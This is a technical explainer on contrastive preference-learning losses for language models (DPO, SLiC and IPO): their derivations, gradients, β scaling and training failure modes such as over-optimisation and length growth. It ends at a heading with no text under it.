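# Contrastive preference learning: how DPO, SLiC and IPO differ, why their training can go wrong, and what calibration tries to fix

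## How a human choice between two responses becomes a training loss

Contrastive preference learning is a family of methods for training language models on human comparisons. A rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training then raises the probability that the model produces the picked response relative to the other. Earlier methods needed a second model to score responses and reinforcement learning to train on the scores. In their basic form, contrastive methods need neither. The best known are Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) and Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). *Cal-DPO* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) groups these three under the name contrastive preference learning. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) uses the same name for a separate algorithm for sequential decisions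 such as robot control.

All of these methods work on the probability of a whole response. A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

Here π stands for the model, which this literature calls the policy. A product of hundreds of small probabilities is awkward to handle, so researchers add their logarithms instead. The sum, called the sequence log-probability, falls as a response gets longer, regardless of quality. For example, 100 tokens with probability 0.5 each give about −69, and 200 such tokens give about −139.

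Preference training usually starts from a model that developers have already trained on prompts paired with good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. A frozen copy of that model then serves as the reference model, π_ref. But a model that learns to summarise by imitation can only be as good as the summaries it imitates, as Zhao, Joshi and colleagues note in *SLiC-HF* (2023). Training on comparisons can take a model past this limit, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an excellent one.

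Each entry in a preference dataset holds a prompt, the chosen response y_w and the rejected response y_l. Two common datasets in this literature are Reddit TL;DR, which has some 64,000 comparisons between summaries of forum posts, and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless set, which has 170,000 dialogues that each end in a pair of replies. Most preference datasets record only one rater's choice or the majority's, so they do not show how much people would have disagreed.

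### From choices to rewards

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects choices to scores. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward r(x,y), and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends on the difference:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

The function σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten to both rewards doesn't change the probability, because the gap stays the same.

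Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method before 2023, uses this model in two stages. Developers first train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Its loss on each pair is −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), which is small when the network scores the chosen response well above the rejected one. They then train the policy to maximise

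E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average E runs over responses that the policy itself generates. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

The divergence between the policy and the reference is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. With the policy first, it grows large when the policy often produces responses that the reference would hardly ever produce, while with the reference first, it grows large when the policy rarely produces responses that are common under the reference. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference. Without this penalty, the policy could drift towards odd text on which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

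The second stage usually uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses, scores them, and raises the probability of those that score better than expected. PPO clips each update so that it doesn't move the policy too far, and it needs an extra critic network to estimate the expected score (Liu, Fang and colleagues, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025).

### The optimum, and the term that cancels

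This objective has an exact solution, and DPO follows from it. The derivation is that of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Write the KL term inside the average, then divide by −β, which turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

E[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x,y)/β]

The reward can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies π_ref(y|x) by exp(r(x,y)/β). The resulting weights do not sum to one, so divide them by their total, Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β). That gives a proper distribution:

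π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise, written in terms of π*, is KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is at its minimum, zero, only when π equals π*. The optimal policy is therefore π*, which is the reference model reweighted by exponentiated reward.

Suppose the reference gives three possible responses, A, B and C, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives them probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. With β = 0.5, it gives them 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80, because a smaller β weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference.

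For real text nobody can compute π* this way, because Z(x) sums over every possible response. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different responses of 100 tokens. The way round this is to run the formula backwards and solve it for the reward:

r(x,y) = β · log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from the other, the two copies of β log Z(x) cancel:

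P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(β · ρ), where ρ = log[π*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]

Each logarithm in ρ is a log-ratio, also called the implicit reward, which measures how much more likely the policy makes a response than the reference does. Their difference ρ is the margin. Everything in this expression comes from two language models that the developer already has. DPO replaces π* with the policy in training and takes the negative logarithm, which turns the reward model's loss into a loss on the policy that needs no reward model. SLiC and IPO apply other functions to the gap between the two responses.

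The equivalence with RLHF holds at the exact optima, assuming that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the policy can represent any distribution, and that the reference gives every response some probability. It does not describe the path that training takes. For example, a smaller β permits a larger departure from the reference in the objective, but β also multiplies the gradient, so reducing it makes the training steps smaller. In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model by plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. The divergence from the reference was 0.54 per token at β = 0.01 and 0.83 at β = 0.002, but at β = 0.0005 the policy barely moved. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW partly hide this effect.

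### What the cancellation leaves open

The subtraction that removes Z(x) also removes any information about the absolute probability of either response. Suppose the reference gives the chosen response probability 0.25, the rejected response 0.25 and all other responses together 0.5. One policy changes these to 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and another changes them to 0.04, 0.01 and 0.95. Both make the chosen response four times as likely as the rejected one, so the margin is log 4 and the DPO loss is identical, even though the first policy gives the chosen response more often than the reference does and the second rarely gives either. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the DPO and IPO losses both control the ratio between the two responses' probabilities but leave each probability free to move away from the reference.

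In principle, the level is fixed because probabilities must sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues prove that among all rewards that differ only by a term depending on the prompt, exactly one has the form β log(π/π_ref). But the sum covers all possible responses, while each comparison in a dataset covers only two. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme case with three responses, where the data compare two of them twice, with opposite labels, and never include the third. The probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both minimise the DPO loss.

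However, the chosen response's probability should sometimes fall. In the example with A, B and C, a rater would usually prefer B to A, but at β = 1 the exact optimum lowers B's probability from 0.30 to 0.29 because C is better than both. Comparing only A and B is not enough to determine whether B's probability should rise or fall.

### Why the methods caught on in 2023

DPO and SLiC were attractive mostly for practical reasons. Zhao and colleagues note that PPO uses value and reward networks, which may each be as large as the policy and usually sit in memory beside it. They add that PPO samples responses inside the training loop, which slows every step, and that tuning it takes specialist knowledge. DPO needs only the log-probabilities of two fixed responses under the policy and the frozen reference model, and its loss takes a few lines of code. SLiC-HF, the version of SLiC for human feedback,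 doesn't need the reference model either.

Early results suggested that the savings did not reduce quality. On TL;DR, with GPT-4 as the judge, summaries from Rafailov and colleagues' DPO model beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. Zhao and colleagues compared a 770-million-parameter SLiC-HF model with the published outputs of a 6-billion-parameter PPO model, and raters preferred SLiC-HF in 66% of cases. This second result is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the SLiC-HF model relied on an 11-billion-parameter ranking model to label its training pairs and wrote somewhat longer summaries. At matched lengths, the two systems were about equal. Both comparisons also came from the developers of the new methods. The results support little more than the claim that contrastive training was a competitive substitute for PPO that needed less compute.

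### What "unstable" and "inefficient" mean

When people call PPO "unstable", they generally mean that its gradient estimates vary widely from one batch of samples to the next. Contrastive losses avoid this because they fit fixed pairs by ordinary supervised learning. When people call contrastive training "unstable", they can mean any of five separate problems, and a method can fix one without fixing the others.

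The loss may have no finite optimum. Let α be the share of all raters who would prefer y_w. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) shows that perfect optimisation of RLHF or DPO multiplies the reference model's ratio of chosen to rejected probability by (α/(1−α))^(1/β). With β = 0.1, the multiplier is 3^10, or 59,049, if three in four raters prefer y_w, and about 3.5 billion if nine in ten do. If all of them do, it is infinite, so training can widen the margin indefinitely. A dataset with one label per pair looks unanimous even where raters would have split. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) restates the concern that led to IPO: without a separately learnt reward, training loses a source of regularisation, and DPO may settle on a policy that gives one answer with near certainty.

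The probability of chosen responses may fall during training even as the loss improves, an effect researchers call likelihood displacement. When Xiao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO, the chosen responses' log-ratios dropped below zero while their margin over the rejected responses kept growing.

Quality may peak early in training and then decline, a pattern known as over-optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues' scaling-law study trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR with DPO, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β. In GPT-4's judgement, runs that let the model move far from the reference model did best after about a quarter of the data and then got worse. Over-optimisation is a different problem from likelihood displacement, in which the chosen responses become less likely. Win rates at first rose while that likelihood fell, and dropped only after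 it had fallen further.

Responses may also keep getting longer during training. In the Helpful and Harmless data, chosen replies are only about 5% longer than rejected ones. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, nonetheless found that DPO nearly doubled the length of a model's answers within the first tenth of a pass through that data. The model's win rate peaked at that point, while length and divergence from the reference kept rising. GPT-4 was the judge and favours long answers, so the early peak may partly reflect this bias. Zhao and colleagues saw the same growth when they trained SLiC-HF directly on human-labelled pairs. The calibration loss fell as expected, but response length never stabilised.

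Finally, "inefficient" can mean that training lowers the loss without correcting the pairs that the model ranks wrongly. This is separate from computational efficiency, where DPO does well. Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO and looked at training pairs where the reference model had given the rejected response the higher probability. By the point of lowest validation loss, DPO had reversed fewer than 10% of them. This happens because the margin measures change from the reference, so a pair that the reference ranks very wrongly can improve a great deal and still be wrong. If the rejected response begins with a log-probability 20 higher than the chosen one, then at β = 0.1 the pair's loss must fall from 0.69 to 0.13 before the order flips. For a gap of 50, it must fall below 0.007.

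Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of a model's quality. In their runs, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the policy was close to the reference model. As the policy moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell.

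## The losses of DPO, SLiC and IPO side by side

Most comparisons treat DPO, SLiC and IPO as three functions of one number, the margin between the chosen and the rejected response. This is hard to see in the original papers because they use different symbols, and because the SLiC-HF loss has an extra term and no reference model.

### The losses as published

For a single pair, Rafailov and colleagues write DPO's loss as

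L = −log σ(β·log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β·log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])

The DPO loss is the loss used in logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. The quantity inside the sigmoid is the predicted log-odds that a rater picks y_w. "Direct Preference Optimization" uses a β of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for TL;DR.

The SLiC-HF loss of Zhao and colleagues is

L = max(0, δ − log π(y_w|x) + log π(y_l|x)) − λ·log π(y_ref|x)

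The term with the maximum is a hinge loss. It is zero when the chosen response's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by at least δ, and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall. The other term, weighted by λ, is ordinary supervised training on y_ref, a target text such as a human-written summary. The subscript does not refer to a reference model.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give IPO's loss as

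L = τ·(ρ − 1/(2τ))²

where ρ is the same margin as in DPO and τ does the job of β. This is a squared error, which trains the margin towards the fixed value 1/(2τ). They derive it from an objective that maximises the probability of winning a comparison, without the Bradley-Terry model.

### One function of one number

Let z = βρ be the scaled margin. DPO's loss is then −log σ(z), which equals log(1 + e^(−z)). With τ = β, IPO's loss is (z − 1/2)²/β², which is (z − 1/2)² up to a constant factor.

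SLiC fits this form only after two changes, which Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) made in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*. They dropped the supervised term, and they replaced each log-probability with a log-ratio to the reference model. Dividing the hinge by δ then sets the required gap to 1, with β = 1/δ. The three functions are:

- DPO: f(z) = log(1 + e^(−z))
- SLiC, in the hinge form with a reference model: f(z) = max(0, 1 − z)
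- IPO: f(z) = (z − 1/2)²

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) generalised this pattern in *Generalized Preference Optimization* (GPO). They treat each pair as a classification problem. A loss that counts 1 for a pair in the wrong order and 0 for a pair in the right order is flat almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't minimise it. Statisticians have long used convex (bowl-shaped) functions in its place. GPO takes a convex function that slopes downwards at z = 0 and applies it to the scaled margin.

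The recipe also yields losses that nobody had yet used for preference training. One is the exponential, e^(−z), from the classification algorithm AdaBoost. Another is the truncated quadratic, (max(0, 1 − z))², which has a squared penalty below its target, as in IPO, and none above it, as in SLiC. Such unifications are still common. For example, *Suan* (2026), a paper on safety training, puts most direct alignment losses under one general objective.

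The GPO paper writes IPO as (z − 1)², which doubles the target margin. At β = 0.1, the published loss has its minimum at a margin of 5, where the policy has multiplied the reference's ratio of chosen to rejected probability by e^5, or about 148. The GPO version has its minimum at a margin of 10, where the multiplier is about 22,000. To reproduce a published IPO run with the GPO formula, a developer therefore has to double β. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) uses the original target of 1/(2β), while *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) uses (z − 1)², with a target of z = 1. The slip probably comes from the classification literature, where (z − 1)² is the usual squared loss.

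### Loss and slope at four margins

Gradient descent widens a pair's margin when the slope f′(z) is negative and narrows it when the slope is positive. When the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, every pair starts at z = 0.

| z | DPO loss | DPO slope | SLiC loss | SLiC slope | IPO loss | IPO slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | −0.50 | 1.00 | −1 | 0.25 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | −0.38 | 0.50 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
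| 1 | 0.31 | −0.27 | 0 | −1 below, 0 above | 0.25 | +1 |
| 2 | 0.13 | −0.12 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 | +3 |

At z = 2, DPO still widens the pair's margin, at about a quarter of its initial strength. SLiC's gradient is zero, so it doesn't push the margin either way. IPO narrows the margin, at three times its initial strength. DPO's slope shrinks towards zero as z grows but never reaches it, so no finite margin minimises its loss on a single pair.

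The losses also differ when a margin has moved the wrong way. At z = −2, the slope is −0.88 for DPO, −1 for SLiC and −5 for IPO. DPO's slope is never steeper than −1, but IPO's steepens without limit as z falls. A few pairs with very negative margins can therefore dominate an IPO batch, which is a drawback if their labels are wrong.

The slope also determines which training pairs still affect the model late in training. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) scores each pair by its estimated influence on a validation set. Under DPO the score includes the factor 1 − σ(z), so a pair with a large margin scores close to zero, while under the hinge loss a pair scores exactly zero once z passes 1.

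### The gradient they share

The policy's parameters enter each loss only through z. Written out,

z = β·[log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)] − β·[log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)]

The reference model is frozen, so the second bracket is a constant and has no gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is

∇f(z) = β·f′(z)·(∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x))

The expression in brackets is the direction in parameter space that raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. For a given model and pair, it is the same in DPO, SLiC and IPO. The methods differ only in the number in front, β·f′(z), which is also the only part that the reference model affects.

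The losses differ in one scalar weight per pair, and that weight can decide whether training works at all. Rafailov and colleagues tested a loss that raises log π(y_w|x) and lowers log π(y_l|x) with the same weight for every pair throughout training. In the common form this is f(z) = −z, whose slope is always −1. On TL;DR prompts, the resulting model produced long strings of the word "when". DPO differs from this loss by weighting each pair by σ(−z). At a very small β, however, z stays near zero and the weight stays near 0.5 for every pair, so DPO comes close to the linear loss. Kruzhilov finds the same limit in a rescaled version of DPO, and describes it as less regularised and not a default replacement for DPO.

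The two log-probabilities have equal and opposite weights in this gradient, but the probabilities do not. The derivative of log p with respect to p is 1/p, so the smaller probability has the larger derivative. *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) shows that in DPO the derivative with respect to the rejected response's probability is π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x) times as large in magnitude as the one for the chosen response. If the chosen response is 100 times as likely, the factor is 100. The result does not depend on f, so it also holds for IPO and for the hinge loss wherever its slope isn't zero. This ratio alone doesn't determine how the two probabilities move, because training changes parameters that both probabilities depend on.

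The shared gradient also explains why a different f cannot fix the absolute level of either response, which DPO leaves open. Let a be the log-ratio of the chosen response and b that of the rejected one. The loss is f(β(a − b)), and adding the same amount c to both leaves it unchanged:

f(β((a + c) − (b + c))) = f(β(a − b))

IPO sets a target only for the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' log-ratios. At β = 0.1 the target is 5, so the loss is zero for log-ratios of +2.5 and −2.5, 0 and −5, or −20 and −25. In the last case the policy makes the chosen response about 500 million times less likely than the reference does. In a real model, both log-ratios can shift together during training because the two responses share parameters with each other and with all other text, but the loss doesn't change if they shift by the same amount.

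### The two versions of SLiC

The original SLiC-HF loss and the hinge form with a reference model differ in two ways, and each changes what training does.

The original hinge compares raw log-probabilities. Suppose the starting model gives the rejected response a log-probability 20 higher than the chosen one. With δ = 1, the original loss stays positive until the gap has shifted by 21, when the model ranks the pair correctly. With a reference model and β = 1, the hinge reaches zero after a shift of 1, while the rejected response is still ahead by 19. If the chosen response instead starts 20 ahead, the original hinge is zero from the first step, but the reference form still trains on the pair. The original loss therefore trains the model to rank the pair correctly, while the reference form, like DPO and IPO, trains it to shift the gap from its starting value. This is why Chen and colleagues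 found so many training pairs that stayed in the wrong order.

The original hinge loss compares raw log-probabilities without correcting for length. This is a drawback because a long chosen response usually starts with a much lower log-probability than a short rejected one.

The other difference is the supervised term, −λ·log π(y_ref|x). Minimizing it pushes up the probability of y_ref, regardless of how the probabilities of other texts change. If the log-probabilities of y_w, y_l and y_ref all fall by 5, the hinge does not change, but the total loss rises by 5λ. A common shift in log-probabilities therefore changes the original SLiC-HF loss, but not the DPO loss, the IPO loss or the later hinge form.

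How directly this term keeps the chosen response probable depends on y_ref. Zhao and colleagues first tried the human-written target from the supervised dataset, which raises the chosen response's probability only as far as the two texts share wording. They also tried the best of several sampled candidates. When a ranking model picks that candidate in a knockout tournament, the winner is also the chosen response in some of the training pairs, so the term raises its probability directly. The two options gave similar win rates.

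Zhao and colleagues included the regularization term in SLiC's loss to keep the policy close to its starting point without storing a second copy of the model. In earlier work on SLiC, which ranked candidates by their similarity to a reference text instead of by human preference, a KL penalty used for the same purpose performed about as well.

Liu and colleagues then left out the supervised term because it did not significantly improve their final metrics. Those metrics were mainly win rates, so they don't show whether the term had kept the chosen responses' probability from falling. Liu and colleagues also compared the hinge loss with and without a reference model. They trained a 770-million-parameter model directly on human-labelled TL;DR pairs and had a larger language model judge its summaries against the supervised targets. The version with a reference model won 66.6% of comparisons and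 the version without one won 60.5%. On the helpfulness dialogues, the figures were 22.9% and 15.7%. The reward model used in training gave the opposite order on TL;DR, 83.9% against 86.9%, which they take as a sign that the version without a reference model was exploiting the reward model's errors. When the pairs came from the starting model's own samples, the judged difference on TL;DR shrank to about one percentage point. These results are decent evidence for adding a reference model, but they don't test the original loss because both versions omitted the supervised term.

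Later papers use the name SLiC for both versions. *RainbowPO* (2024), a comparison of design choices in preference training, keeps the original loss with its supervised term. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* uses the name for the hinge loss with a reference model and credits Liu and colleagues with the change. Tang and colleagues mention the supervised term but leave it out. A benchmark result for "SLiC" therefore often doesn't measure the effect of a loss that acts on absolute probability.

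### Why one β means different things

The same value of β implies different margins in the three methods. At β = 0.1, IPO's target is a margin of 5, SLiC's hinge loss reaches zero at a margin of 10, and DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The SLiC-HF paper also uses the letter β for the required gap in one formula. A larger β in that formula means a larger separation between the responses, the reverse of its meaning in DPO.

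Tang and colleagues offer a way to compare the methods near the start of training, when z is small. Any smooth f is then close to a quadratic:

f(z) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)·z + ½·f″(0)·z²

Replacing z with βρ and averaging over the dataset gives a constant plus two terms:

f′(0)·β·E[ρ] + ½·f″(0)·β²·E[ρ²]

Since f′(0) is negative, the term with E[ρ] falls as margins grow, so minimising it trains the policy towards the preferred responses. The term with E[ρ²] is smallest when every margin is zero, as it is when the policy equals the reference, so it acts as a penalty on moving away from the reference. The balance between the two terms depends on |f″(0)/f′(0)|, which Tang and colleagues use as a measure of regularisation strength. The quadratic has its minimum where z is the inverse of this ratio, so a larger ratio puts the minimum at a smaller z.

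| Loss | f′(0) | f″(0) | Ratio | Minimum of the quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | z = 2 |
| IPO as published, (z − 1/2)² | −1 | 2 | 2 | z = 1/2 |
| IPO in the GPO paper, (z − 1)² | −2 | 2 | 1 | z = 1 |
| SLiC, hinge form | −1 | 0 | 0 | none |

By this measure, DPO's β must be four times the τ of published IPO to regularise equally strongly, or twice the β in the GPO paper's version of IPO. For example, DPO at β = 0.1 starts out like published IPO at τ = 0.025, since both quadratics have their minimum at a margin of 20. This broadly matches the GPO paper's experiments, in which the squared loss does best at a lower β than the logistic loss.

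The quadratic approximation becomes less accurate away from z = 0. For DPO, its slope at z = 1 is −0.25, close to the true −0.27. At z = 2 its slope is zero, where the true slope is −0.12, and at z = 4 it is +0.5, where the true slope is −0.02. Beyond z = 2, the quadratic therefore pushes z back down, which DPO's loss never does. For the hinge, the approximation understates the regularisation. The hinge is a straight line around z = 0, so its ratio is zero, which would mean no regularisation, yet the hinge stops pushing z up at z = 1. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the expansion does not suit SLiC. They argue from the shape of the whole curve instead, and conclude that DPO needs a higher β than IPO or SLiC.

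Even where the quadratic approximation is accurate, its penalty differs from the KL penalty of RLHF. E[ρ²] averages over responses in the dataset, while KL(π ‖ π_ref) averages over responses that the policy generates. Tang and colleagues prove that the two penalties have the same gradient if the pairs come from the current policy. With a fixed dataset, the gradients can differ. In a constructed example with one parameter, the squared penalty has several local minima, some of them far from the reference, so gradient descent on it may not bring the policy back to the reference.

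Papers also differ on the constant factor in front of IPO's loss. Azar and colleagues include a leading τ, but *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* and Kruzhilov leave it out. The factor scales the gradient without moving the minimum. At the start of training with β = 0.1, the derivative of the loss with respect to the margin ρ is −0.05 for DPO, −0.1 for the hinge, −1 for IPO with the leading factor and −10 for IPO without it. Halving β halves DPO's initial gradient, leaves IPO's unchanged with the factor, and doubles it without. Under plain gradient descent, a comparison at one shared β and one learning rate would mostly measure these differences in scale. Adaptive optimisers cancel much of the difference unless the loss also has a supervised term, because that term's relative weight then depends on the factor.

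DPO's loss depends only on the product of β and the margin ρ, so its values can't be compared between runs with different β. A loss of 0.31 corresponds to a margin of 10 at β = 0.1 and a margin of 100 at β = 0.01. Kruzhilov shows runs that have nearly identical loss curves but differ several-fold in their KL divergence from the reference model.

DPO also has a practical stopping point, even though it has no target. Suppose that updates to a pair become negligible once the gradient β·σ(−βρ) falls below some tolerance t, which depends on noise, the learning rate and the length of training. Solving for the margin gives

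ρ = (1/β)·log(β/t − 1)

For β below 2t, the gradient starts below the tolerance t, so the policy stays at the reference. The final margin is largest at β ≈ 4.6t and shrinks for larger β. DPO's final margin therefore depends on the optimiser as well as on β, whereas IPO's target depends only on β.

Variants that rescale the log-ratio also change what β means. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models from Liquid AI, lists a β of 5.0, 50 times DPO's usual default. But its losses are length-normalised, meaning they divide log-ratios by the number of tokens. For two responses of 200 tokens each, this β is equivalent to 0.025 on the full log-ratios, a quarter of the default.

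### What each loss assumes about preferences

The three functions also respond differently to disagreement among raters. Suppose a share α of raters prefer y_w to y_l and the dataset records many of their votes. A rater who disagrees adds the same pair with the labels swapped, so the average loss on the pair is

α·f(z) + (1 − α)·f(−z)

Minimising this for each f gives the scaled margin that training would reach if it could set the pair's margin freely:

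| Share preferring y_w | DPO | SLiC, hinge form | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | anything from −1 to 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 100% | no finite value | 1 or more | 0.50 |

DPO's optimum under the Bradley-Terry model is log(α/(1 − α)), the log-odds of the preference. Log-odds stretch differences near certainty. Going from 90% to 99% adds 2.4 to the optimum, while going from 50% to 59% adds 0.36. IPO's optimum is α − 1/2, so a nine-point increase adds the same amount anywhere on the scale. The optimum for SLiC's hinge loss depends only on which response the majority prefers, not on how strongly raters agree, so a 60% preference and a 90% preference lead to the same margin.

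Bradley-Terry also constrains how preferences for different pairs relate. If 75% of raters prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, the odds multiply, and the model predicts that 90% prefer A to C. Real preferences can break this rule, or even form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. DPO then finds the scores that fit best. Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF still share an optimum even then, provided the best-fitting rewards are finite, so a failure of Bradley-Terry affects both methods equally.

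β inherits some of this. Kruzhilov points out that DPO's β is really the KL coefficient divided by a noise scale, which describes how erratically raters choose between responses of different reward. The usual derivation sets the noise scale to 1. If raters are twice as noisy as that, the same KL penalty calls for half the β.

IPO does not assume the Bradley-Terry model. Its optimum depends on how often each response beats a random response from the data, which is well defined even when preferences are cyclic. However, the proof that the loss on sampled pairs matches IPO's objective assumes that the two responses in a pair are drawn independently from the same distribution. A dataset that always pairs a strong model's answer with a weak model's violates this assumption. The proof that the optimum is unique also requires the data to cover every response that the reference can produce. If the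 data leave some out, many different policies minimise the loss, as with DPO.

SLiC was introduced without a model of preferences. Zhao and colleagues consider this an advantage because human comparisons yield a ranking, and converting them into scores adds noise. Liu and colleagues later interpreted SLiC's hinge loss as a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for a boundary with a clear gap on either side. A support vector machine only separates the classes, while logistic regression, which corresponds to DPO, estimates probabilities. The table shows the same difference between SLiC and DPO.

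### Memory

For a policy with p parameters, PPO holds 4p parameters in memory during training and the original SLiC-HF holds p, according to Zhao and colleagues. DPO, IPO and the hinge form with a reference model hold 2p if the reference stays loaded. The reference uses less memory than the policy because it is frozen and needs no gradients or optimiser state. For a 7-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter, the reference takes about 14 gigabytes.

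If the dataset is fixed, the reference model's log-probabilities for each pair never change, so developers can compute them once, store two numbers per pair and unload the model. DPO and IPO then need no more memory for model weights than SLiC-HF, and slightly less computation per step if SLiC-HF has to process y_ref as a third text. This saving is much harder to get when training keeps generating new pairs from the current policy, because the reference model has to score each new response.

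## The view that DPO overfits because its loss has no floor

DPO's loss on a pair keeps falling however large the margin gets, and Azar and colleagues argue that this makes DPO overfit. When one response always wins in the data, training can keep widening the margin, and the KL penalty no longer holds the policy near the reference. They designed IPO so that its loss has a minimum at a finite margin.

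### One objective with two special cases

The argument starts from a general objective called ΨPO (Ψ is the Greek letter psi), which rewards a policy for winning comparisons:

maximise E[Ψ(P(y preferred to y′))] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y comes from the policy and y′ comes from μ, the distribution that supplied the responses in the dataset. Ψ can be any function that never decreases. The optimum has the same form as in RLHF, a reweighted reference model:

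π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(g(y)/τ)

where g(y) is the average of Ψ(P(y preferred to y′)) over responses y′ from μ.

DPO is the case where Ψ turns a probability q into its log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)). If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the log-odds of preferring y to y′ are r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant, so the objective becomes the RLHF objective, which has the same optimum as DPO. IPO is the case where Ψ is the identity, Ψ(q) = q, which gives the method its name. The policy then maximises the probability that its response is preferred.

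The two choices differ most when a preference is nearly certain. If every rater prefers y to y′, the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite reward gap, which remains infinite when divided by τ. The optimal policy therefore gives y′ a probability of zero, however large τ is. With the identity, g always lies between 0 and 1, so the optimal policy can multiply the reference policy's probability ratio between two responses by at most e^(1/τ), or about 2.7 when τ = 1.

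Small samples of raters are often unanimous, even though raters as a whole rarely are. If 80% of raters prefer y, three votes all go to y about half the time, and five votes do so about a third of the time. With one vote per pair, as in most preference datasets, the sample is always unanimous. Chen and colleagues ran into this problem when they calculated DPO's ideal policy for a dataset with four votes per pair. To avoid dividing by zero when the votes were unanimous, they replaced the losing response's share of zero with 0.001. Even with this change, DPO's ideal policy at β = 0.1 multiplies the reference's ratio by about 10^30.

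RLHF trains its reward model on the same labels, so in theory it has the same problem. Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF does better in practice because its reward model underfits. Regularisation keeps the rewards finite, so the KL penalty can still keep the policy close to the reference model. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model. Azar and colleagues accept that stopping training early can also limit overfitting.

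### Where IPO's target comes from

At the optimum of ΨPO, the margin between any two responses is (g(y) − g(y′))/τ. In IPO, g(y) is simply the rate at which y beats a random response from μ. A natural loss is therefore the squared error

E[(ρ(y, y′) − (g(y) − g(y′))/τ)²]

These win rates are unknown. The dataset only has labels, so let I be 1 if the rater preferred y and 0 if they preferred y′. Azar and colleagues prove that replacing g(y) − g(y′) with I changes the loss only by a constant. This holds across all pairs because the margin is a difference between two log-ratios, and because y and y′ are drawn independently from the same distribution. It need not hold for a single pair, where I averages to the probability that y beats y′ rather than to g(y) − g(y′).

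Each comparison then enters the loss twice, once in each order. With the chosen response first, I is 1 and the target is 1/τ. With the rejected response first, I is 0 and the target is 0. Reversing the order also flips the sign of the margin, but squaring removes the sign. The average of the two terms is

½(ρ − 1/τ)² + ½ρ² = (ρ − 1/(2τ))² + constant

The target of 1/(2τ) is the midpoint between 0 and 1/τ.

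### The bandit experiments

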